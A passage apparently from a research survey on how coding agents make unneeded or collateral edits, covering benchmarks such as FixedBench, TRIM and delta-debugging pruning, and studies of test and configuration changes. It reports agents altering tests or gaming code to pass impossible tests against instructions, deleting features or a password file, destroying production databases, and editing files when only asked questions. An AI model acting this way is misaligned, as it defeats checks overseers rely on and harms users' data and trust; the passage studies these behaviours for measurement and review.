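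The wrong patches also made the issues harder to resolve. Given only the issue text, Sonnet 4.6 resolved 8.7% of these issues when it started from the wrong patches, compared with 27.3% when it started from the original code. With permission to leave the patched code unchanged, it resolved 6.0%. A team that used such instructions to prevent needless edits would therefore miss more half-finished repairs.

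A low rate of unneeded edits is consequently weak evidence of good judgement unless the same agent also changes code that needs it.

### Whether the unneeded edits were unwanted

Some edits that FixedBench counts as failures could be improvements, such as a fix for the same fault elsewhere in the code.

Gloaguen and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to classify what Sonnet 4.6 did in each run, based on the commands it ran and their results. They compared 130 runs in which Sonnet 4.6 did not edit the code with 70 in which it did.

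| Behaviour | Left the code alone | Edited the code |
|---|---|---|
| Looked at the repository's history | 63.8% | 31.4% |
| Tried to reproduce the problem before editing | 49.2% | 30.0% |
| Stated that the bug was already fixed | 90.8% | 25.7% |
| Added a test | 69.2% | 41.4% |

In 87.1% of the runs with edits, the agent fixed a similar problem instead of the one in the issue. In 47.1%, it made an edit that did not change what the program did. A run could do both. Edits with no effect are hard to defend as improvements, although an owner might not mind them. The fixes to similar problems are harder to judge, because some of those problems may have been real.

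The SRI Lab describes a run in which GLM-5 found that an earlier commit had already fixed the reported issue. The model then wrongly identified a bug in an unrelated part of the code and committed a change without checking whether it had any effect. In another run, GPT-5.4 mini edited a database tool in Django before running any tests or looking at the commit history.

The classification is approximate. On 50 runs that people had also classified, 80.5% of the labels GPT-5.4 assigned were correct, and it found 75.0% of the labels people had assigned. GPT-5.4 and people disagreed most about edits with no effect, which GPT-5.4 reported more often, so the 47.1% figure may be too high. Nobody asked the projects' developers whether they would have accepted any of the edits.

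FixedBench can also miss collateral change because it ignores any file without a programming-language extension such as .py. If an agent received the page-count issue after it had been fixed, and changed only the continuous-integration file so that failing tests no longer blocked a merge, FixedBench would record that the agent had left the code alone.

### Later models

More recent results suggest that agents still tend to edit correct code. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, asked agents to review pull requests against a project's conventions and fix any problems. Five of the pull requests had no known defect, and each model reviewed each one five times.

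| Model | Left the code alone | Made an unneeded edit | Deleted the new feature | Average lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9 of 25 | 16 of 25 | 0 | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 0 | 8.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 25 | 20 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 21.6 |

The two newer and larger models changed the code every time. However, five pull requests are a very small sample, and the agents could not easily confirm that the code worked because they had no tools for compiling it or running its tests. An instruction to fix any problems also suggests that there are some.

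In other runs on the same pull requests, agents had to fix whatever an automatic checker reported. The checker reported nothing that needed fixing, and the agents made no edits in any of the 75 runs. Wynter's company sells the checker, and the two groups of agents had different instructions, so the result does not show that the checker prevented the edits. It fits FixedBench's finding that agents hold back from editing when their instructions allow them to do nothing.

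Users can also prompt needless changes by complaining about correct work. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested five Gemini models, from 3.5 Flash-Lite to 4.0 Argon. In one set of patch reviews, a mistaken complaint led the models to abandon correct work in 9 to 28% of cases. The rate fell below 1% when the models recorded what they had checked and how confident they were before reading the complaint. Simply telling an agent to stand firm made it more likely to ignore real mistakes.

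Wynter also planted defects in 25 other pull requests. In 44 of 125 runs without the checker, Fable 5.1 eliminated the defect by removing the new feature, usually by deleting a file that the pull request had added. This shrinks the pull request's diff against the main codebase, so a measure of the diff's final size would improve even though the feature was gone.

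## Finding the minimal patch by removing edits

Most issues come without a known minimal patch. A researcher can estimate one by deleting part of an agent's patch and rerunning the tests. If they pass, the deleted part was unnecessary for passing them, and the researcher repeats the process on what remains. The method needs no developer patch. It also doesn't penalise an agent for solving the problem in its own way, because it only removes edits from the agent's own patch.

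### Delta debugging

The standard algorithm for this kind of search, delta debugging, began as a way to find the cause of a failure. In *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, Cleve and Zeller (2000) use it to find the changes that made a previously working program fail. In one example, a new version of the debugger GDB differed from the old one by 178,000 lines in 8,721 changes. After 470 tests, the algorithm found the single change that caused the failure.

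To shrink a patch, the search has to preserve a success instead of a failure. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Divide the pieces of the patch into two groups of about equal size.
2. Apply each group on its own to the original code and run the tests. If they pass, discard everything outside that group and return to step 1.
3. If no group passes on its own, leave out one group at a time and test the rest. If the tests pass, discard the group that was left out and continue with the others.
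4. If that fails too, divide the pieces into twice as many groups and repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Stop when every group is a single piece and the tests need all of them.

The result is 1-minimal, meaning that removing any single remaining piece makes the tests fail. It may not be the smallest passing patch, because the tests might still pass if two or more pieces were removed together. Ruling that out would mean testing every combination, which is over a million for a patch of 20 pieces. For *n* pieces, delta debugging takes at most *n*² + 3*n* tests, or 460 for 20 pieces, and about log₂ *n* in the best case.

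The search is faster when the groups contain changes that depend on each other. Nearly all the GDB tests gave no clear result, because an arbitrary selection of changes seldom produced a consistent program. When Cleve and Zeller grouped the changes by function, the number of tests fell from 470 to 97.

### Deleting pieces of the invented patch

Suppose the tests for the invented example check the page count for 41 items and also run the code in src/views.py. The two-line fix passes them on its own, so the other 40 of the agent's 42 lines are removable. A program that deletes one piece at a time would not get that far:

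| Piece left out | Lines | Result of the tests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous-integration edit | 2 | Pass | Delete |
| New test | 8 | Pass | Delete |
| Input validation | 10 | Pass | Delete |
| Renaming in src/views.py | 8 | Fail, because the old name no longer exists | Keep |
| Renaming in src/utils.py | 12 | Fail, because the new name does not exist | Keep |
| Fix | 2 | Fail, because the page count is wrong | Keep |

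The program stops at a 22-line patch. This patch is 1-minimal, but it is eleven times as long as the smallest one because neither half of the renaming can be removed without the other.

Delta debugging does better here. If the fix, validation and test form the first group, that group passes, and the algorithm discards both halves of the renaming. It then finds that the fix passes alone. But delta debugging can also keep unnecessary edits. Suppose the fix consists of an import and a line that uses it, and the pieces come in the order import, renamed helper, corrected line, renamed calls. Neither half of that list passes, no piece passes alone, and leaving out any one piece breaks the code, so the algorithm keeps the whole renaming.

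Goel and colleagues judge which edits a patch needs by removing one block at a time, so they would count this renaming as needed. The opposite mistake is also possible, since two edits that each make the other redundant would both look unneeded. This seems to be rare. Goel and colleagues also classified blocks using a stricter check than the task's tests alone, and 6,710 of 6,724 patches still passed that check after they removed all the blocks classified as unneeded.

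The result also depends on how the patch is divided into pieces. If the validation is directly beside the fix, a program that deletes whole hunks must keep or drop all 12 lines together.

Deleting the new test would be a mistake, even though the remaining tests pass without it. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in code that agents had written for 271 tasks. The agents' added tests caught 68.1% of the bugs, while the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%.

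### Searching the agent's history

Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, apply deletion to agents' patches and use the agent's log to choose the groups. They call the removable part of a patch "CodeSlop" and define its amount as

len(AP) − len(AP*)

AP is the agent's patch, and AP* is the shortest patch that can be made by deleting parts of AP and still completes the task correctly. A patch's length is the number of lines it adds and deletes, so the invented patch has 42 − 2 = 40 redundant lines. No program can establish in general that a patch is correct, so the tool TRIM uses tests and only approximates AP*.

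An agent usually edits, runs some tests, and edits again. TRIM replays this history and keeps the edits that survive in the final patch. It then searches in three stages:

1. It groups the edits made between one test run and the next into a sequence, which represents one attempt at a repair, and tries removing whole sequences.
2. It regroups the surviving edits by file and tries removing all the edits to a file.
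3. It tries removing single edits.

TRIM accepts a removal only if the tests still pass and the patch gets shorter. The full version repeats each stage until no further removal succeeds.

Mathai and colleagues illustrate the search with a memory leak in the Linux kernel. SWE-agent changed 21 lines in five hunks of one file over three attempts. The first two attempts failed the test and the third passed, but the edits from all three stayed in the patch. TRIM could remove the first attempt and then the second without bringing back the leak. It could also remove two of the third attempt's three edits. The remaining edit changed three lines and was identical to the developers' fix.

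In the invented example, TRIM's success would depend on when the agent renamed the helper. If the agent changed both files between two test runs and did nothing else, TRIM would remove the whole renaming in its first stage. If the agent also made the fix between those runs, TRIM would have to keep all of those edits in the first stage. It would then fail to remove either half of the renaming separately and stop at 22 lines.

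### Results on kernel bugs

Mathai and colleagues tested TRIM on patches from four agents for Live-kBench, a collection of 534 recent Linux kernel vulnerabilities. TRIM has to start from a successful repair, so only the 433 repaired bugs could be used. In 140 of these the agent had made only one edit, so the evaluation covers the other 293. The only test TRIM used was the script that reproduces the crash.

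| Agent | Lines removed as whole sequences | Lines removed by the full search |
|---|---|---|
| CrashFixer | 16.4% | 32.9% |
| OpenHands | 13.3% | 26.6% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 17.4% | 26.0% |
| SWE-agent | 5.6% | 17.9% |

On CrashFixer's patches, a version of delta debugging that deletes hunks removed almost as much as TRIM, 31.5%, but needed about 5,200 tests, compared with TRIM's 2,600. A kernel test takes about 30 minutes, so TRIM saved roughly 1,300 hours of computing. It needed at most 16 tests for any one bug, compared with up to 43 for delta debugging. The agent's history therefore reduced the number of tests without making the final patches noticeably shorter.

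Because a shortened patch can pass the crash script without being a proper repair, Mathai and colleagues also had a language model judge whether each patch was equivalent to the developers' fix. The share of bugs with an equivalent patch rose slightly for CrashFixer and fell for the other three agents. OpenHands had the largest drop, from 21.54% to 20.41%. They describe this as a drop of about 1%, which is the change in percentage points. The number of bugs with an equivalent patch fell from 115 to 109 out of 534, a relative drop of about 5%.

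### What TRIM leaves in place

Mathai and colleagues tested TRIM on SWE-bench Verified, using patches that SWE-agent had written with Claude Sonnet 4. TRIM checked its removals with tests that the agent had written or run. After the removals, 327 of 330 patches still passed the benchmark's hidden tests. This check used only the tests that the fix should turn from failing to passing, so damage to other features would not have counted as a regression.

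TRIM removed 63.5% of all lines in the 327 patches, but only 20.0% of the patch lines in files that were already in the repository.

| Kind of file | Share of its lines that TRIM removed | Share of all removed lines |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary scripts | 100% | 49.6% |
| Build and configuration | 100% | 35.8% |
| Documentation | 100% | 0.2% |
| Source code | 20.4% | 11.5% |
| Tests | 18.6% | 2.9% |

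Temporary scripts made up half of the removed lines, and a simple rule about new files might have caught many of them. TRIM also removed all configuration and documentation edits, which is less clearly an improvement. In the invented example, it would correctly delete the edit that allows merges when tests fail, but it would also delete a useful correction to the manual, because no test depends on either edit.

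TRIM removed nothing from 237 of the 327 patches. Those patches are not necessarily minimal, because TRIM can't divide a single edit. If an agent replaces a 20-line function in one edit to correct one line, TRIM has to keep all 40 changed lines. Mathai and colleagues therefore regard their reductions as a lower bound on the redundancy. That is reasonable for redundancy inside an edit, but weak tests can make the reductions too large.

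### Agents that shrink their own patches

Mathai and colleagues also asked an agent to shrink the patches. They gave mini-SWE-agent, mostly running Gemini 3 Flash, the same tests TRIM used and up to six hours for each patch. A result counted as a failure if, for example, the bug came back, the patch grew, or the agent changed the wrong files.

| What the agent received | Failed attempts | Lines removed |
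|---|---|---|
| The final patch | 3.8 to 6.8% | 2.1 to 5.5% |
| The history of edits | 25.5 to 44.9% | 10.5 to 13.4% |
| Both | 11.6 to 17.5% | 2.4 to 6.4% |

The ranges cover patches from the four original agents. Agents that had to reconstruct the patch from its history had the highest failure rates but also made the largest reductions. Agents that were given the patch seldom broke anything but removed little. Changing the model did not solve this. On CrashFixer's patches, Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed at most 9.9% of the lines, compared with 10.5% for Gemini 3 Flash and 32.9% for TRIM.

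### Whether the extra code is left over from exploration

Mathai and colleagues conclude that large patches come from the agent's search. An agent tries an idea, finds it doesn't work, and leaves the edit in place because it has no reason to clean up. This would also fit the larger patches that Luo and colleagues found in systems with iterative refinement.

Goel and colleagues tested this explanation on newer models and found little support for it. They traced each block of the final patch to the step in which the agent last changed it, and a language model labelled most of those steps by purpose. Of 3,987 unneeded blocks of code, only 154 (about 4%) came from steps in which the agent was exploring, reproducing the bug or testing an idea. Steps that applied the fix produced 83%, and steps that revised it produced 11%. Temporary scripts and debugging output almost never remained in the final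 patch.

Part of the disagreement may come from how the two studies define their terms. Goel and colleagues count a step as a fix if the agent treats the change as part of its solution. An early repair that failed its tests and stayed in the patch could therefore be a fix in their study and a leftover in the other. The kernel results support both accounts. Between a third and two thirds of the lines that TRIM removed belonged to sequences it could remove whole, which look like abandoned attempts. The rest came from sequences that also contained something the test required.

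Claude Sonnet 4 left many temporary scripts behind, but the newer models rarely do. For current agents, the evidence favours Goel and colleagues' view that most unneeded code is written as part of the fix. If so, cleaning up after failed experiments would remove little of it.

### Code that is removable and wanted

An edit counts as removable if the available tests still pass without it, but tests leave a lot of behavior unchecked. In *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018) looked for methods that the tests run but whose entire body can be deleted without making any test fail. They examined more than 28,000 methods and found such cases in every project. For most of the cases they studied closely, developers did not think better tests would be worth the effort.

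Error handling is especially likely to be removed by mistake, because tests mostly cover runs in which nothing goes wrong. Research on debloating, the automatic removal of unneeded code from finished programs, has repeatedly found this problem. *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation* (2026) reports that debloating tools often remove essential error handling and logging because test cases rarely reach them. *Large Language Models-Aided Program Debloating* (2025) reports that existing methods often introduce more security problems than they remove.

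The input validation in the invented example could be such a case. If visitors can set the page size in the web address, a value of zero might crash the page without these ten lines. No test uses a page size of zero, so every deletion method described here would discard them.

Goel and colleagues applied the same check to developers' patches to measure how much the results depend on the tests. Of 1,317 blocks of code that developers had written for SWE-bench Verified issues, 434 (33%) could be removed without failing the task's tests. Much of that code was probably still necessary. The researchers then had a language model write short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. Removing 363 of the 434 blocks changed the scripts' output, which leaves 71 blocks, or about 5% of the total. The paper reports 3% because it averages over patches, and the same average for the tests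 alone is 14%.

They also ran such scripts on 3,559 removable blocks from agents' patches, and compared the results with the developer's version of the program.

| Result | Share of removable blocks |
|---|---|
| The developer's version behaves as the program does with the block | 35.5% |
| The developer's version behaves as the program does without the block | 44.6% |
| The comparison is mixed, or the developer's version matches neither | 8.5% |
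| Removing the block changes nothing that the scripts print | 11.5% |

More than a third of the removable code did something the developer's fix also did, so deleting it would have made the repair worse. The 44.6% that changed the program in ways the developer did not are better candidates for collateral change, although some owners would still want those changes, and the validation might well be one of them. Only the last 11.5% fit the usual idea of unnecessary code. The scripts are imperfect. When a second model wrote them for 388 of the blocks, its scripts detected changed behaviour in 81%, compared with 89% for the first model's.

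Whether agents or developers appear to write more unneeded code depends on the check used. The table shows the average share of blocks in a patch that are needed.

| A block is needed if removing it | Developers | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| fails the task's tests | 86.4% | 88.7% |
| fails the tests or loses behaviour that the developer's version has | 97.0% | 92.5% |
| fails the tests or changes behaviour in any way | 97.0% | 97.8% |

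The second check favours developers because it uses their patches as the standard. The third counts an unrequested change as needed just because it has an effect. None of the three checks is neutral, so a claim that a patch is minimal means little unless the check used is stated.

Outside a benchmark, a team doesn't have the hidden tests, so it has to prune with the tests it can see. Goel and colleagues tried several ways of choosing which blocks of code to delete, and judged the deletions by the second check in the table above. In one, they asked models to justify every hunk of a patch and drop any that the models could not justify.

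| Delete a block if | Deleted blocks that were unneeded | Unneeded blocks that the method deleted |
|---|---|---|
| the project's existing tests still pass | 22.0% | 45.3% |
| the agent's own tests still pass | 39.6% | 66.5% |
| both sets of tests still pass | 46.3% | 67.3% |
| the model cannot justify it | 65.7% | 35.5% |
| both sets pass and the model cannot justify it | 67.7% | 27.1% |

Stronger tests made the deletions more accurate, but even with both sets of tests, more than half of the deleted blocks were needed, and 10.9% of patches no longer resolved their issue after pruning. TRIM had only three failures in 330, perhaps because it could use the various tests in the agent's log, while Goel and colleagues reran a single test command from the log along with the project's tests. Asking the model for a justification broke only 1.8% of patches. The models seem to have used information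 that the tests don't capture. Among blocks that could be removed without failing the task's tests, they dropped 40.5% of those that made a change the developer had not made, but only 14.7% of those that matched the developer's behaviour.

An agent's tests can also prevent unneeded code from being removed. If the agent in the invented example had written a test for its input validation, deleting the validation would make that test fail, so the pruning would keep both. In a simulation by Goel and colleagues, the agents' own tests prevented the removal of 22.7% of the unneeded blocks.

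### Smaller fixes of a different design

Deletion can only find patches made of edits already in the agent's patch, so a 1-minimal patch can still be much larger than it needs to be. Mathai and colleagues chose this limit because searching through every possible fix would be far harder.

Removing edits can't produce a smaller fix that needs code the patch doesn't contain. For example, the earlier patch adds a required argument to a function and updates its nine callers. If the tests cover every caller, removing edits still leaves changes in all ten files. Giving the argument a default value would change only one file, but that default isn't in the agent's patch, so a person, the same agent, or a model trained to rewrite patches would have to write the smaller fix.

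## Edits to tests and configuration

Removing an edit and rerunning the tests does little to help judge changes to tests and settings, because the remaining tests usually pass either way. Line counts are not much better. In the invented example, the edit to the continuous-integration file is 2 of the agent's 42 changed lines, but it affects every later change to the project. For example, a patch that breaks the page count next month could reach the main codebase despite a failing test. The renaming is ten times as long, but visitors to the website would never notice it.

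### File roles and operations

A reviewer can find such edits sooner by noting the role of each file and what the edit does to it. An edit weakens a file if the new version lets through something the old version would have stopped. The examples in this table are invented.

| Role | Add | Change | Weaken | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production code | Validate input | Rename a helper | Ignore an error instead of reporting it | Remove a feature |
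| Tests | Test a fixed bug | Update an expected value | Accept any positive number instead of exactly 3 | Remove a failing test |
| Build and continuous integration | Test on a second operating system | Rename a step | Let failing tests through | Remove the step that runs the tests |
| Dependencies | Add a library | Move to a newer version | Allow any version instead of a checked one | Remove a library |
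| Permissions | Restrict a new page to staff | Rename a user group | Let every user edit a page | Remove a login check |
| Documentation | Explain a new option | Correct an example | Soften a safety warning | Remove a page |

Edits that weaken or delete something need the closest reading when they fall in the rows for tests, continuous integration and permissions, because those files check or restrict everything else. The invented patch has one such edit, and a reviewer who started there would see the patch's worst change after reading two lines.

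A patch that adds a dependency, which is a library the program uses, usually records only the library's name and version. The library's own code runs as part of the program and may be far longer than the patch, but it isn't counted in the patch's size.

Software can usually infer a file's role from its name and location, but many Python projects keep their dependencies and test settings in the same file, and a permission check can be a single line in ordinary production code. Software can also easily detect additions and deletions. Edits that weaken a test or check are harder to detect because the effect depends on what the edited line does.

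### Welcome and unwanted test edits

Suppose the website in the invented example already has a test for the page-count function. An agent could edit the tests in four ways:

| Edit | Lines in the diff | What a reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Add a test that expects 3 pages for 41 items | 8 added | Whether the new test fails on the old code |
| Change the expected value from 2 to 3 | 1 deleted, 1 added | Which value the project wants |
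| Accept any result of 1 or more instead of exactly 3 | 1 deleted, 1 added | Whether anyone needs the exact number |
| Delete the test | 8 deleted | Whether the function still exists and another test covers it |

The second edit may be required. If a developer wrote the old test when the function rounded down, the test expects 2, and a correct fix will fail until someone changes that number. But an agent that could not repair the function might change a correct 3 in the test to a 2, and the tests would pass. Both edits replace one digit on one line, so they score the same on every measure of footprint and locality. A reader can find the correct number in the issue, which is not part of the patch.

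Loosened checks are easier to recognise. Changing a check from "exactly 3" to "1 or more" weakens the test regardless of the issue description, because the new check accepts everything the old one did and more. Deleting a test is reasonable if the agent was asked to remove the function being tested, but otherwise usually needs an explanation.

Running the code can settle some of these questions. A good regression test fails on the old code and passes on the new code. A reviewer can check whether a rewritten test is weaker by planting small bugs in the program and counting how many each version of the test catches. Both checks need a working copy of the program as well as the diff.

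Large studies of pull requests mostly have to rely on the text of the tests. In *Testing with Coding Agents*, Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026) compared 18,375 merged pull requests that showed signs of a coding agent's involvement with 95,759 that did not, all from the same 391 Java projects. They looked at assertions, the statements in a test that check a result, and counted an edited assertion as one removal and one addition. In a typical project, pull requests with signs of an agent removed or rewrote an assertion in 14.0% of the tests they modified, and the others did so in 13.9%. Milanese and colleagues point out that these counts don't show whether a test became weaker, since a rewritten assertion may be stricter.

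Milanese and colleagues also counted a more obvious kind of weakening, in which a pull request left a test with no checks of its own when it previously had at least one. Such a test fails only if the code crashes. This happened in 0.79% of the tests modified in pull requests with an agent (458 tests) and 0.49% of those modified in the others (1,658 tests). A few pull requests accounted for most of the cases, and some may be harmless refactorings that moved the checks into a shared helper. The statistical model, which adjusted for differences between projects, gave the opposite result, with agents removing all of a test's checks less often in a typical project. Milanese and colleagues conclude that their data do not show whether agents weaken tests more often than developers do. The data also leave out pull requests that reviewers rejected, which may include the worst test edits.

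### How often agents include tests

A measure that counts test edits against an agent would discourage it from updating tests, which agents often don't do. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor et al., 2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents in Java and Python projects. Of the 4,387 that changed code outside the test files, only 49.6% also changed a test. Some of the rest may not have needed a test change, since 38% of those in Java were categorized as documentation. In Python, however, 71% of the pull requests without test changes were new features or bug fixes.

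*Do Autonomous Agents Contribute Test Code?* (2026) reports that the share of agents' pull requests that touched a test file grew from 31% to 52% during 2025. Agents that mostly wrote features or fixed bugs included tests more often than those that did a lot of documentation work.

The available comparisons suggest that people leave out tests more often than agents do. In a typical project in the Java study, 55.0% of pull requests with an agent changed test code, compared with 45.8% of other pull requests of the same size. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found test edits in 23% of agents' commits and 13% of other commits.

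The two groups in the Java study also edited tests differently. Pull requests with an agent were about 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to add a new test, 5 to 8 points less likely to modify an existing test, and 1 to 4 points less likely to delete one. Leaving old tests unchanged lowers the risk of weakening them, but they can become out of date. Milanese and colleagues cite a benchmark by Shang and colleagues in which three coding agents repaired failing tests but did worst on tests that still passed and no longer checked the updated behaviour, which give an agent no error message.

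Dipongkor and colleagues ran merged pull requests with and without the agents' test changes to measure what share of the agents' new lines the tests executed. The test changes increased that share in 35.9% of the Java pull requests that changed both code and tests, and in 22.5% of the Python ones. In many of the Java pull requests, existing tests already ran every new line, so the share could not increase. Most of the Python pull requests without an increase did add tests, but those tests ran other code.

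Results on SWE-bench Verified are more favourable to agents. Goel and colleagues found that 81.5% of agents' patches on that benchmark edited a test file. In their experiment with planted bugs, tests that the agents had added or strengthened caught 102 (22.7%) of the bugs that the benchmark's own tests missed. If a rule against extra edits had led the agents to omit their tests, those 102 bugs would have gone undetected.

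### Changing tests to obtain a pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to measure how often agents break their instructions to pass a test. They took tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, and altered the tests to contradict the task description. They told the agents to follow the description, to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong. An agent that obeys will fail the altered tests, so any pass means the agent broke its instructions.

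Each task had two versions. In one, a single test expects a wrong result. In the other, two checks contradict each other, which makes the fault easier to see. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a single wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory checks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the contradictory version and o3 passed 49%. The models passed the puzzles much less often, and GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of those with a single wrong test.

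On the tasks with contradictory checks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder changed the tests in more than 79% of the passes that Zhong and colleagues classified. GPT-5 and o3 more often left the tests alone and wrote production code that satisfied them without doing what the description asked. A rule that flags every edit to an existing test would therefore catch most of the Claude models' violations but miss many of GPT-5's. Language models asked to detect the violations found only 42 to 65% of them on the SWE-bench tasks.

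These rates don't show how often agents tamper with tests in daily work, because every task was impossible to pass honestly. The agents also had up to ten attempts, with a report of the failed tests after each. Allowing several attempts raised the average rate on contradictory tasks from 33% to 38%. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. But the instructions were stricter than most users' would be, and with looser ones, GPT-5's rate on the contradictory tasks rose from 54% to 66%.

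Letting the agents end the task by flagging it for a person reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. On FixedBench, giving agents permission to change nothing had a similar effect.

Evidence from real projects is less direct. Dipongkor and colleagues looked at the Java pull requests in which agents changed tests without increasing the share of new lines that tests executed. In those where existing tests did not already run every line, agents deleted 82 tests and added 31. These tests come from at most 41 pull requests, so a few large ones could account for most of the deletions. The deleted tests may also have covered code that no longer exists. In the much larger Java collection, test deletions were less common in pull requests with an agent than in others. Neither study shows whether an agent deleted a test to make the tests pass.

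### Why benchmarks miss these edits

In SWE-bench, an agent's edits to test files don't affect its score, as Goel and colleagues note. After the agent finishes, the scoring program restores the original test files, adds the tests that came with the developer's fix, and runs them.

This keeps the score fair, but anyone who reads only the score won't see the edits. Suppose four agents all repair the page-count function correctly. The first does nothing else, the second adds a good regression test, the third deletes a test for another feature, and the fourth changes the project's settings so that failing tests no longer block merges. All four get full marks, even the fourth, because the benchmark runs the tests itself and never uses the project's continuous-integration server. The project's owner would gain a test by merging the second patch, but would lose one by merging the third and lose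 the protection of the whole test suite by merging the fourth.

FixedBench also ignores test edits, but for a different reason. It counts needless changes, and a new test may be useful. Both benchmarks could still keep the information. A scoring program could save the agent's version of the tests before restoring the originals, then report how many tests the agent added, how many it deleted, and how many lost all their checks. Those counts would not show whether the owner wanted the edits, but they would distinguish the second agent from the third.

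### Configuration and dependency changes

Agents rarely edit the files that control testing and deployment. *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations* (Ghaleb, 2026) examines 711,923 file changes by five coding agents. YAML files made up 3.25% of these changes, and about a third of the YAML changes were to continuous integration or deployment files, which is about 1.1% of all file changes. The paper's abstract, however, gives 3.25% as the share for continuous integration and deployment files alone. Of about 33,600 pull requests, 2,383 (7%) changed at least one such file.

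Reviewers merged 67.8% of the pull requests with these changes and 71.8% of the others. Automated builds succeeded at similar rates, 75.6% and 74.9% respectively. Ghaleb takes this as a sign that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their other code. But build success is a poor guide to collateral change. The edit in the invented example would make a failing build succeed, so a large number of such edits would make the agents' changes look more reliable.

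Ghaleb did not record whether anyone had asked for the changes. Many probably were requested, since setting up automatic tests is a common task and new features often need new deployment settings. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) treats such settings as part of what a program needs to run, and reports that pull requests from agents took 3.24 times as long to merge when they changed both application code and infrastructure. The delay could come from more careful review or the need to involve a second team, so it isn't evidence that the changes were unwanted.

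Dependency changes are even less well documented. Neither Ghaleb nor Goel and colleagues count them separately, so neither study shows how often agents add or upgrade libraries that nobody asked for. These changes would be easy to count, because projects in most languages list their libraries in a file with a standard name, but deciding which ones the task needed would require reading the request.

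### Harm outside the patch

Coding agents can also do harm outside the repository, for example by deleting other files or changing a live database. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang et al., 2026) cites two such incidents, and a diff of the source code could be empty in both. In 2025, a Replit agent destroyed more than 1,200 database records during a deployment task. In 2026, an agent running in the code editor Cursor erased a company's production database and its backup.

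Qu and colleagues built OverEager-Gen to measure how often agents go beyond an ordinary, harmless request. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder with five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth is the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent would delete the junk and ask about the rest. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five. Developers usually keep password files out of the repository to prevent leaks, so the worst of these deletions would usually not appear in a patch.

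The benchmark has 500 scenarios. Qu and colleagues ran them about 7,500 times in total on four products: Claude Code, OpenHands, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Each scenario has a list of forbidden actions, and a run counts as overeager if the agent takes any of them. The researchers recorded the agents' commands and file edits and compared the files before and after each run.

Each of the 76 scenarios had two versions of the request, one that stated what the agent was allowed to do and one that didn't. Three models were each tested on both versions in Claude Code.

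| Model in Claude Code | Overeager runs, scope stated | Overeager runs, scope not stated |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

GLM-4.6 overstepped in none of the 76 scenarios when the request stated the limits, and in 13 (17.1%) when it did not. A benchmark that always states the limits would therefore miss most of the problem. But the size of the effect is uncertain. In the full set, where the scenarios also varied in other ways, leaving out the limits raised GLM-4.6's rate by only 2.6 percentage points. MiniMax-M2.7 overstepped in 21.1% of the 76 scenarios without stated limits in one run, but in 6.6% when they were repeated.

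The choice of product made a larger difference. On the full set, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and 1.1% in OpenHands, which prompts the user before continuing. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than the other three products, so its low rate does not seem to come from doing less work.

The rates may be somewhat too high. A human reviewer checked 50 of the runs and agreed with only 76% of the automatic verdicts that an agent had overstepped. All the mistaken verdicts came from one type of scenario, which was also among the most common sources of overeager runs for nearly every combination of product and model. Unrequested configuration changes were another common type, and the reviewer found no mistaken verdicts there. Some of these changes would appear in a patch but might take up only a line or two.

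### Edits in answer to a question

A patch also doesn't record what the user asked for. If the user only asked a question, even a one-line edit goes beyond the request. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested this with 100 real sessions between developers and Claude Code. They cut each session partway through and had a language model take over as the user. The model asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as why some code was slow, and never requested a change.

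A different model then took over as the agent. Kimi K3 edited files in 31 of the 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When a user asked how feasible an extension would be, DeepSeek V4 Pro built it and replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." In another session, a user asked Kimi K3 why it had chosen one way of handling a failure over another. Kimi K3 agreed with the implied criticism and edited three files, adding a change the user had not mentioned.

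The language model that played the user also wrote the results of the agent's commands, so no real files changed. Lim and Neo had a person check ten of the sessions, who agreed with the automatic verdict in seven. In the other three, the agent had edited only comments or documents, which the person did not count. If those ten sessions are typical, only a little over half of the recorded cases involved changes to a program's behavior, though ten is too few for a reliable estimate.

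Some users would have welcomed the edits, since a question about slow code can be a polite request to speed it up. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a stricter rule in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, a study of 20,574 real sessions. They count an unrequested action as a failure only if the developer visibly objected, for example by complaining or correcting the agent. This is closer to the definition of collateral change, but it misses changes the developer didn't notice.

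## What reviewers accept, reject and complain about

If an unrequested edit counts as a failure only when someone objects, measuring failures requires a record of objections. Open-source pull requests provide one, because they store the proposed change, the reviewers' comments and the decision to merge or close. Reviewers reject larger pull requests slightly more often, but they seldom give size or extra edits as the reason. If patch size revealed collateral change, they would reject large pull requests more often and also complain about the extra edits in them.

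### Size in human code review

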